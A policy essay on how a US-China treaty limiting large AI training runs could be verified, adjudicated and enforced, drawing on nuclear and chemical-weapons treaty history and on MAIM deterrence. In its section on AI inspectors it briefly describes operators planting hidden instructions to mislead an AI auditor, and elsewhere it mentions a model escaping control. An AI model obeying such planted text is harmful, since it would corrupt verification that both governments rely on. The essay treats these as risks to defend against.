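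AI companies would have to reveal the timing and size of their largest runs, and a leak could help competitors. In return, they would know that their rivals faced the same duty. Large companies could also afford to keep records more easily than small ones. Writing about AI and nuclear risk in November 2026, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that private involvement has an advantage because commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to secret military programmes.

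Beijing can probably impose duties on its companies with less public argument, but it still faces domestic obstacles. Perry World House warns that strongman rule, like polarised politics in democracies, can prevent negotiations or stop governments from carrying out agreements. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. A foreign monitoring device might therefore alarm Chinese officials even if it revealed no military secrets.

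In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of strategic miscalculation and damage to mutual trust. In its account of the September 2026 summit, it likewise endorsed dialogue and human control. Neither statement amounts to accepting inspectors. The Soviet Union also said it supported a test ban but, as Krass explains, it regarded attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as equivalent to espionage. The agreement to declare large training runs would involve monitoring without limits on training. If Chinese officials reason as their Soviet counterparts did, they might accept inspections more easily alongside a cap on training, because the cap would at least restrain the United States as well.

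China's position can change, however. It rejected the 1963 treaty as superpower hypocrisy, but a Chinese expert had joined the Group of Scientific Experts by 1986, and China signed the comprehensive treaty in 1996. Perry World House, which cites the scholar Wu Riqiang on China's arms control tradition, considers understanding Chinese thinking essential to any new approach to nuclear risk.

### Joint trials of AI monitoring

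Daley proposes that American and Chinese experts test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. They would first agree on a threat model, a written description of what a cheat could do and with what resources. They would also disclose who paid for the work, let independent teams repeat it and publish the margin of error. A jointly trusted panel could examine sensitive methods in private and release only its conclusions, so that the trials did not teach cheats how to avoid detection.

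A trial for the agreement to declare large training runs might use a cluster of 1,000 chips that does inference for customers. One team would sometimes use the tricks in the threat model to hide a training run among the normal work, and another team would try to detect it. Both governments would decide beforehand what counted as a detection and which measurements to discard, the issue that divided the scientists in 1959. The teams could use published models and public data to avoid exposing secrets, as the seismologists did by practising on earthquakes.

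More attempts give a more precise estimate of how often monitors catch hidden runs. If they caught 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would be about 70–97%. If they caught 90 of 100, it would narrow to 83–94%. Such a result would make it harder to claim that monitoring never works or never fails. But it would apply only to the tricks the teams had tried, and an opponent could always propose another.

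Trials would also have to measure what sensitive information the monitoring reveals. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but this does not show that a whole system could protect secrets from a hostile state. Each side could also learn about the other's equipment from the trials, so he suggests that the two countries might start with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

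Verification is also harder for AI because hardware and training methods change within months, whereas the seismologists worked for 20 years on a problem whose physics stayed the same. Daley therefore wants short cycles of testing and revision. The two governments should agree in advance how new results would change the accepted figures. When Washington presented its new seismic data in January 1959, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected Moscow to see this as a "breach of faith". Reviewing the evidence on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, would let either side report a newly discovered trick without seeming to want an excuse to leave the talks.

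## Who decides whether a state has broken the treaty

Two governments can learn from joint trials how often a monitor catches hidden training, but not what a particular alarm means. Resolving an alarm requires collecting the evidence behind it, stating what that evidence shows, and declaring whether a state has broken the treaty. A treaty can give each of these tasks to a different body, though people often treat them as one job.

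In the imagined Texas case, inspectors collect evidence by copying the operator's logs. Suppose analysts then find that training the two companies' models took a combined 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that most of the training code is identical. That finding is a matter of fact, but whether the United States has broken the agreement also depends on how the parties interpret the rule about related runs. Declaring a violation means accusing a government and can lead to penalties, so states have almost always kept that decision for themselves.

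### How earlier treaties divided the work

| Body | Who collects the evidence | Who states what it shows | Who declares a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (US-Soviet strategic arms agreements of 1972) | Each side's intelligence agencies | Each side | Each government |
| Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) | Each side's inspectors until 2001, and its intelligence agencies | Each side | Each government |
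| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague | International inspectors | Its Technical Secretariat | Its member states, first through an Executive Council of 41 |
| IAEA | International inspectors | Its Director General | A Board of Governors of 35 states |

The two commissions gave American and Soviet officials a private place to raise complaints. Neither could rule on a complaint, but they could clear up misunderstandings. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos in Soviet missile fields and suspected they were extra launchers. Soviet officials said they were launch control posts. American officials kept asking and watching, and accepted the explanation in 1977, as the State Department told Congress the following year. Krass, whom Baker and colleagues quote, thought such a commission should serve only to preserve agreements and build confidence.

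The IAEA's Board of Governors can take years to declare a state in non-compliance after the agency reports hidden nuclear work, or not do so at all. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The Board did not declare Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. In 2004 the agency reported secret experiments in South Korea, and the Board expressed concern but did not declare non-compliance. South Korea's experiments were far smaller than Iran's, though its alliance with the United States may also have helped its case.

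The OPCW's members at first allowed its fact-finding mission in Syria to determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2018 they gave the Secretariat the power to name those responsible. In 2020 its investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Secretariat had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The Executive Council took up the finding in July 2020, more than three years after the attacks, and endorsed it although Russia, China and Iran voted against it.

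National regulators can also collect evidence and pass it on, which Harack and colleagues call indirect verification. They expect inspected states to prefer this method because a domestic agency can shield secrets, but they expect inspecting states to want direct access. The agreement to declare large training runs would use company records for indirect verification and visits by the joint secretariat for direct access.

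### Who has sent the inspectors

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 at a research sprint in April 2026. Inspectors from an international institution appeared in 47.4% of the multilateral cases and 4.9% of the bilateral ones. If the percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, that is 18 of 38 and 3 of 61. In nearly all the other bilateral cases, the parties inspected each other.

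Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that two states can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate. A state also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But all 10 clauses that protected national technical means, such as satellites, from interference were in bilateral treaties, as were all 7 bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a multilateral AI treaty to combine both approaches, with a new inspectorate and a promise not to obstruct national technical means.

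The data show what states accepted, which may differ from what worked. Several mechanisms often come from one treaty, so there are fewer independent cases than the total suggests. The precedents suggest mutual inspection for a deal between the United States and China alone. The case for an institution strengthens as other countries with chips join.

### The missile dispute that a joint commission could not settle

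In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia also accused the United States of violations involving missile defence and drones.

Either the United States or Russia could call a meeting of the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, according to Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016). The United States waited until October 2016 to do so. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the commission met in Geneva that November, for the first time in 13 years. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent delegations (U.S. State Department, *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva*, 2016). The United States and Russia repeated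 their accusations without resolving them.

The United States and Russia had no shared evidence to discuss. About thirty American inspectors had once lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, but inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, so the American case rested on intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), the public US report described the types of information given to Russia but left out the details of the American claim. Other governments and the public therefore could not check that claim.

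Russia had not proved its own claim that the missile's range did not exceed 500 kilometres. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) called on it to do so and suggested that officials use the commission to resolve the matter. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers and gave the range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that displaying a missile on the ground does not show how far it can fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

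The commission could not find against Russia without Russia's consent, and the parties had not agreed in advance on a test to settle a dispute about range. An AI agreement could do better for declared data centres. If both governments hold the hashes of an operator's records, neither can claim the other invented the data. They can also agree in advance how to re-run a suspicious job. An accusation about a hidden data centre would be much more like the missile dispute, because it would probably rest on intelligence that the accuser did not want to reveal.

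### Iraq, and the difference between missing and hidden

Intelligence agencies can also be confident and wrong. In October 2002 an American National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most US agencies believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq the next month after four years away. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work.

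Neither Hans Blix nor Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the international weapons inspections, cleared Iraq. Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that many banned weapons remained unaccounted for, but warned against concluding too quickly that they existed. In March ElBaradei reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme and said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. Blix asked for a few more months. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. Their own search teams later found no stockpiles, and in 2005 an American presidential commission said the US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

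Cankaya cites Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs. Blix's distinction between items that are unaccounted for and items known to exist would apply directly to chips. If 12,000 chips are missing from a register, inspectors can state that as a fact, but the chips could have been stolen, resold or wrongly recorded rather than moved to a secret data centre.

An inspectorate that reports only what it can show will sometimes miss a well-hidden violation. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s without discovering the large secret nuclear programme exposed after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors in Iraq in 2003 also had no power to make governments wait for them to finish. The Security Council disagreed about what Iraq's conduct justified, and the American and British governments invaded on their own judgement.

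### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for suspicions like these, called a challenge inspection. Any member can ask the Secretariat to inspect a site anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes this as one of the convention's most innovative features. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

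Syria looked like an obvious case for a challenge inspection after the attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 (Greengarden, 2020). Greengarden's article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes such a request as "uncharted territory". Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't ask for challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator, as Russia protected Syria. Governments could also investigate Syria through the OPCW's other missions, without making a formal request.

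An accuser also risks embarrassment. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site hides a violation, and an inspection would expose a real violation half the time. The inspection will find nothing 65% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the site hides a violation is still 54%, but the accused state can announce that inspectors have cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site to justify its request for an inspection.

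The longer challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go unused, the harder it becomes to request the first one. Diplomats would see the first request as a grave accusation, whereas the tenth might seem routine. An expert workshop was already trying to identify the logistical and political problems in 2002 (Tucker 2002, *Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), and the Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging states to set a precedent. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring each side to carry out a few short-notice inspections every year, whether or not it suspects a violation.

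### A hardware fault, a software error or cheating

Most accusations under an AI agreement would probably begin with a small discrepancy, such as an auditor re-running a job and getting a different answer from the one the operator recorded. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in the computer's memory, the auditing software may have misjudged an unusual case, or the operator may have lied. Cankaya points out that monitoring deters less if a cheat can plausibly blame every anomaly on a malfunction.

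Engineers can estimate how many faults to expect. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one that found up to one error per billion device-hours and another that found up to thirty. In the Texas case, 5,900 chips ran for seven weeks, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. If each chip counts as one device, even the higher rate gives only about 0.2 errors over that period. Fault rates in real clusters can be higher. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported six cases of silent data corruption in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. At that rate, the Texas site would have about two. A couple of unexplained mismatches would therefore be normal, but fifty would need an explanation other than hardware faults.

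The pattern of failures also helps distinguish faults from cheating. A random error disappears when the operator repeats the job. A worn-out chip keeps making mistakes whatever job it runs, and a software error affects the same kind of job on every chip. False declarations should cluster around the work the operator wants to hide. If the American, Chinese and third-party auditing computers agree with each other but not with the operator's record, the fault probably lies outside the audit. None of this is proof, because a careful cheat could imitate a failing chip.

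Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each of which discloses more than the last. The series must end in a conclusion that the cause was either a technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps, and considers the nature of an investigation partly a political question. Baker and colleagues offer a list of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings that could fill much of the gap:

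1. The inspecting party asks for clarification.
2. It investigates the suspicious site, company or activity more intensively, for example by checking a larger sample of jobs.
3. With the inspected party's cooperation, it uses more intrusive methods. The automated tests release more information, and people start to examine the records directly. The company's own staff go first, and the other state's inspectors read the code only as a last resort.
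4. In an extreme case, it demands that some or all of the other side's clusters shut down during the investigation.
5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a state cannot assemble a large violation from many ambiguous small ones.

The early steps have few drawbacks and should resolve most faults. An honest state may refuse the third step because it exposes the secrets that the automated system was supposed to protect. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal itself as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide. The adjudicator would then not have to prove what the state was hiding. However, Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors shows that a state may refuse for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

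Partial penalties carry a different risk. If every incident that is 50% likely to be cheating brings half the usual penalty, about half of those penalties will fall on honest states. Governments may accept that risk when the penalty is extra inspections, but not when it is sanctions.

The inspecting party can abuse faults too, by making its auditing computers fake malfunctions to signal secret information. Cankaya calculates that each deliberate fault could leak one bit. The two sides would have to agree on a tolerable rate of faults, and the inspected party could demand its own investigation if that rate were exceeded.

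### Four possible adjudicators

| | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Custody of secrets | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China council | None, because each state judges its own case | Officials with technical advisers | Hours, if both agree | Each rival may see the other's | Very high |
| Neutral secretariat | High, if its members leave it alone | Depends on whom it can hire | Days to years | A third party holds both states' secrets | Low for findings, high if governments must confirm them |
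| Mixed technical panel | Partial, because national members may side with their governments | High | Days to weeks | A few vetted people see them | Moderate |
| Automatic trigger | High, once both sides accept the formula | Limited to what its designers foresaw | Almost immediate | Good, because an alarm can reveal very little | Low, but it can only start an inquiry |

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the treaty. A state with a complaint first notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. (The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.) If the explanation does not satisfy the complaining state, it can take the matter to the Council. The Council may ask the technical body to gather documents and hold closed sessions before it decides.

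But the Council needs the consent of both governments, so it could not find China in breach unless China agreed. The INF commission had the same weakness. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for it by requiring the technical body to pass all its information, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing, so that each can reach its own verdict. Sharing everything conflicts with Daley's requirement that inspectors learn only whether a state complies. The deadlines may also be too long for the biggest sites, since 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two days before the explanation was due.

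Under the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if both governments approve. A US-China agreement could instead let every requested inspection proceed unless both governments cancelled it, which would remove part of the deadlock. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. The draft's limit of 20 inspections per country each year would still protect both sides from harassment.

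A neutral secretariat is better placed to state unwelcome facts, as the OPCW did about Syria. But the United States and China would both worry about spies inside it. They might accept its findings as evidence but are much less likely to let it declare either of them a violator.

A mixed panel might have three American experts, three Chinese experts and three from other countries whom both governments accept. National loyalty could easily split the first six, as it did the seismologists of 1959. The other three would then decide every case, so the two governments would fight hardest over who they should be. Even a divided panel could publish the measurements that all nine accept and explain where they disagree, which would have been useful in the missile dispute.

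Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers so that verification doesn't depend on one state being willing to accuse another. If a site's power use or chip records looked abnormal, an inspection would follow without a request. But a trigger sensitive enough to be useful could produce dozens of false alarms a year, and an operator who knows the formula can try to stay just below the threshold.

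A treaty could combine these options, since they suit different tasks. A trigger could open a case, a panel or secretariat could state the facts, and the two governments could keep the decision to declare a violation. Neither government could then block an inquiry by refusing to begin it. A government that disliked the findings could still attack the panel, but it would have to explain why its own experts had signed them.

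### Finding people to do the work

Any of these bodies needs staff who understand how developers train large models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits service to seven years.

Matching those salaries would be affordable. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the same number of AI engineers would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $300 million would buy fewer than 10,000 chips, enough for one medium-sized data centre. Finding suitable inspectors would be harder, because international organisations rarely pay so much and many candidates would come from the companies they would inspect and hope to return to them.

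Protecting secrets makes recruitment even harder, because inspectors remember what they see. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors examine the most sensitive material in a neutral data centre and report only yes or no for each judgement. Afterwards, a ban might prevent them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. For an engineer who could earn $500,000 a year, a three-year ban would cost up to $1.5 million in lost pay. In the most extreme version, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases, assessors would live in isolation for years.

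### AI inspectors that both sides could trust

AI tools could reduce the number of people needed. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude. It uses measurements such as a cluster's power use, memory use and temperature to assess whether the chips were training a model or running one. It then reports its confidence level and the signals it relied on. In another design, *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files but can answer a question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so 1,000 replies would reveal no more than 250 bytes.

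An operator might hide instructions in its files to mislead an AI auditor (prompt injection). China would also have little reason to trust an American model, which might overlook American violations, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Each government could instead supply its own AI auditor. Both would run inside the isolated auditing environment, and a verdict would be released only if they agreed.

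Comparing two machines' answers works less well for judgements than for arithmetic. Without tampering, two computers that repeat a calculation exactly should always get the same result, but two AI inspectors will sometimes judge the same evidence differently. Suppose each inspector is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree about 95 times and agree on the wrong answer two or three times. Human experts would have to settle the disagreements, and nobody would notice the shared mistakes. Models trained on similar data would probably share more mistakes. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for summarising how customers use Claude, can uncover coordinated misuse, but the company has deliberately not connected its results to automatic enforcement.

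## What happens after a violation is found

Detecting a treaty violation changes nothing by itself. In January 1961, negotiators were arguing about how many inspections it would take to catch a secret nuclear test. The American strategist Fred Iklé thought they were neglecting what should happen after a violation was found. In a Foreign Affairs article that month, "After Detection—What?", he argued that a government tempted to cheat cares most about how the other side will respond. Even a very high chance of detection won't deter it if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé had made the same argument in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*.

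Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the treaty, for example by resuming nuclear tests. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied. Iklé expected restorative measures to deter very little, because a cheat that escapes detection gains an advantage, while one that is caught only returns to the old rivalry. The loss from discovery in the deterrence formula used earlier is then close to zero, so only near-certain detection would deter cheating.

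Punishment deters better, but it also harms the state that imposes it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", in which the injured state pays for more weapons and risks a faster arms race. That state may decide that other policies matter more than punishing a violation that has already happened. Iklé did not expect world opinion to help for long, because "memory is so short".

Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had better tools, including specialised treaty bodies and sanctions aimed at particular companies. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's decisions in the 1990s. But Roberts also noticed that states rarely help to punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. An undeclared Chinese training run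 might likewise alarm few governments besides the United States, unless others feared that the model could escape control.

### Seven responses, from closer inspection to force

A response to a violation has to come in time, hurt the violator enough to matter, and be one the violator believes the other side would carry out. The mildest responses are easy to believe but hurt little, while the most severe would hurt a lot but are hard to believe.

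| Response | Is it fast enough? | Would a great power feel it? | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Days, if agreed beforehand | Slightly | Yes |
| Suspended benefits | Days, if automatic | Only if the benefits are large | Yes, if automatic |
| Chip and trade sanctions | Months or years to take full effect | Yes, but so would the state imposing them | Partly |
| Matching the violation | Weeks or months | Yes, if it had gained a lead | Yes |
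| Withdrawal | Up to a year, if the treaty requires notice | Yes, if it valued the treaty | Yes |
| Sabotage | Hours or days, if prepared | Yes | Uncertain |
| Military force | Hours or days | Yes | Barely, against a nuclear power |

The other parties can also do nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, begins its list of possible responses to past violations with inaction and accommodation.

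Closer inspection is a suitable response to an alarm that is about as likely to be false as true. It punishes no one, so a government can agree to it without admitting guilt. But a government that is cheating loses nothing unless the inspectors find evidence of it.

Suspending benefits works only if the violator has benefits to lose. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access, but the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it can't use that restriction as a new threat. It might first have to sell China more chips, under monitoring, to have something to withhold.

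New sanctions would not affect chips the violator has already installed, and a large cluster could finish a training run long before the state noticed a shortage of new chips. Sanctions could still limit how widely the violator used the model and how soon it trained a better one. But great powers can retaliate, as China did when it restricted rare-earth exports during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States. Sanctions also work better when allies join, and allies may not trust the accuser. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

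A state can match a violation or withdraw from the agreement without anyone's help, so threats to do either are believable. If China stopped declaring its large training runs, the United States could stop declaring its own the same day. Under a ban, matching a violation would take much longer, because the honest state would first have to rebuild its programme. Both responses are restorative in Iklé's sense, so they do little to deter a state that would be content with an open race. Withdrawal also ends the inspections when the injured state most needs to know what its rival is doing.

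The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows that a great power can sometimes be persuaded to reverse a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines it alongside three other cases: Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq and North Korea. It is the only one of the four between two nuclear superpowers. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, and in 1989 Soviet leaders admitted the violation and agreed to do so. The pressure worked because Moscow wanted the new treaty, but it took about six years from the radar's discovery. The radar never became operational during those years, but a developer could train and replace several generations of AI models in the same time.

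### Iran in 2025

Sabotage and force are the hardest responses to judge in the abstract. In a recent case, force was used against Iran's nuclear programme, and automatic sanctions followed.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors declared that Iran was not complying with its obligation to account for nuclear material and activities. Russia and China voted against the finding. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks nine days later.

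The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also left inspectors knowing much less than before. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by 19 November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

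In June 2026, the head of the IAEA said that inspections in Iran would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Five months later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

An attack on a data centre could likewise do damage but leave inspectors knowing less. It would destroy chips that take months to replace, along with the logs and meters that show what the chips had done. If the developer had already copied the model elsewhere, the model might survive and inspectors might have no way to trace it.

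### How snapback gets around the veto

The sanctions came through a mechanism called snapback. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The deal's other members wanted a way to restore them if Iran cheated. New sanctions normally need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them, so Russia or China could have protected Iran.

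Snapback reverses what happens if the Council fails to agree:

1. Any state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. As Britain's ambassador put it in UN News (2025), a notification is all that is required.
2. A 30-day clock starts.
3. The old sanctions return at the end unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted.
4. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.

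The veto therefore helps the accuser instead of the accused. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes this as the purpose of the design.

Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that they offered to use the 30 days to negotiate an extension. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) says the United States, Britain and France effectively vetoed the resolution, though with only four votes in favour it would have failed anyway. The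 restored measures included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and limits on missile development.

Snapback restored the sanctions as designed, but it didn't bring Iran back into compliance. Earlier in September, Iran and the IAEA had signed an agreement in Cairo that covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones, according to a speaker in a United Nations account of a later Council debate. When the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend its agreement with the agency (Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Russia and China said the restored sanctions had no legal force, which matters because governments have to carry out even a penalty that a treaty makes automatic.

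The case is a weaker guide to enforcement between two equal powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack and no Security Council veto, and its economy was far smaller than those of the states punishing it. The snapback rule that Russia and China accepted in 2015 applied only to Iran. An attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so the success of the 2025 bombing does little to make a threat of such an attack believable.

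The reversed default could still be useful between equals. Suppose the United States and China agree to trade certain chips and cloud services, and that access lapses 30 days after either government reports a serious breach unless both vote to continue it. China could not block a penalty against itself, whereas it could in the council of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But because the accuser also judges whether there was a breach, either government could trigger snapback over a false alarm or simply to get out of the deal.

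### Sanctions and force in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues specifies the punishments that most agreements leave vague. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres.

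The draft allows such actions only if a state has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

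A state does not need the Council's permission to act. This partly solves the deadlock problem, because China can't prevent an American response by blocking a finding against itself. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States could also block a finding that its attack had been unjustified.

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for such a treaty, has another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its council has fifteen members and makes most decisions by majority vote, so it could find a great power in violation without that power's consent. This is a good reason to expect the great powers to prefer the first version.

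The draft treats any unauthorised run above its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a fairly small illegal run on a thousand H100s could meet one of the conditions for a military strike. The only remaining constraints would be the requirements that force be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and each government would initially judge for itself whether it had met them.

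A state that left the treaty would still face the threat of force. During the year's notice, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find a requirement that goes this far in earlier treaties. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. The promise not to retaliate is even harder to believe, because a government that had just lost a data centre to a foreign missile would be under enormous pressure to respond.

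### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The threat to sabotage an AI project might exist even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would disable a dangerous AI project before it succeeded. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate.

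The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger them all.
2. Rival powers will recognise the danger and watch for such a project.
3. They can disable it, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, if that fails, by striking data centres or power supplies.
4. A state that expects this response has little reason to try for sole control, so both sides hold back.

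**The first premise depends on how quickly a lead can grow.** Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a short lead could become a very large one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. A government could prepare for this without being sure it would happen, so the premise can matter even if Wildeford and Delaney are right.

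**Dangerous AI projects are hard to detect.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies four difficulties. Counts of chips and data centres can miss better algorithms, as when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials with its efficiency in January 2025. A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it. Work may be spread across many laboratories. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its technology. A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or sabotage a data centre that was only serving customers.

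Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage more accurate. More usefully, they also propose that states add verification, including location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An agreement to declare large training runs would provide some of this verification, but it would also give each side a list of the other's most important sites, which is a problem if both are threatening to attack them.

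**The second dispute about timing concerns red lines.** Deterrence works best if both sides know which act would bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one such red line. David Abecassis of MIRI, who also worked on the draft treaty, objects that recursive self-improvement might then take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that verification could support earlier red lines. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that deterrence depends on some stage of progress being both visible and early enough for rivals to stop what comes next.

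Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat. But a cyberattack that blacked out a country would be obvious to everyone. AI can take over research inside a company one task at a time, so a rival may not know whether the developer has crossed even a well-defined line.

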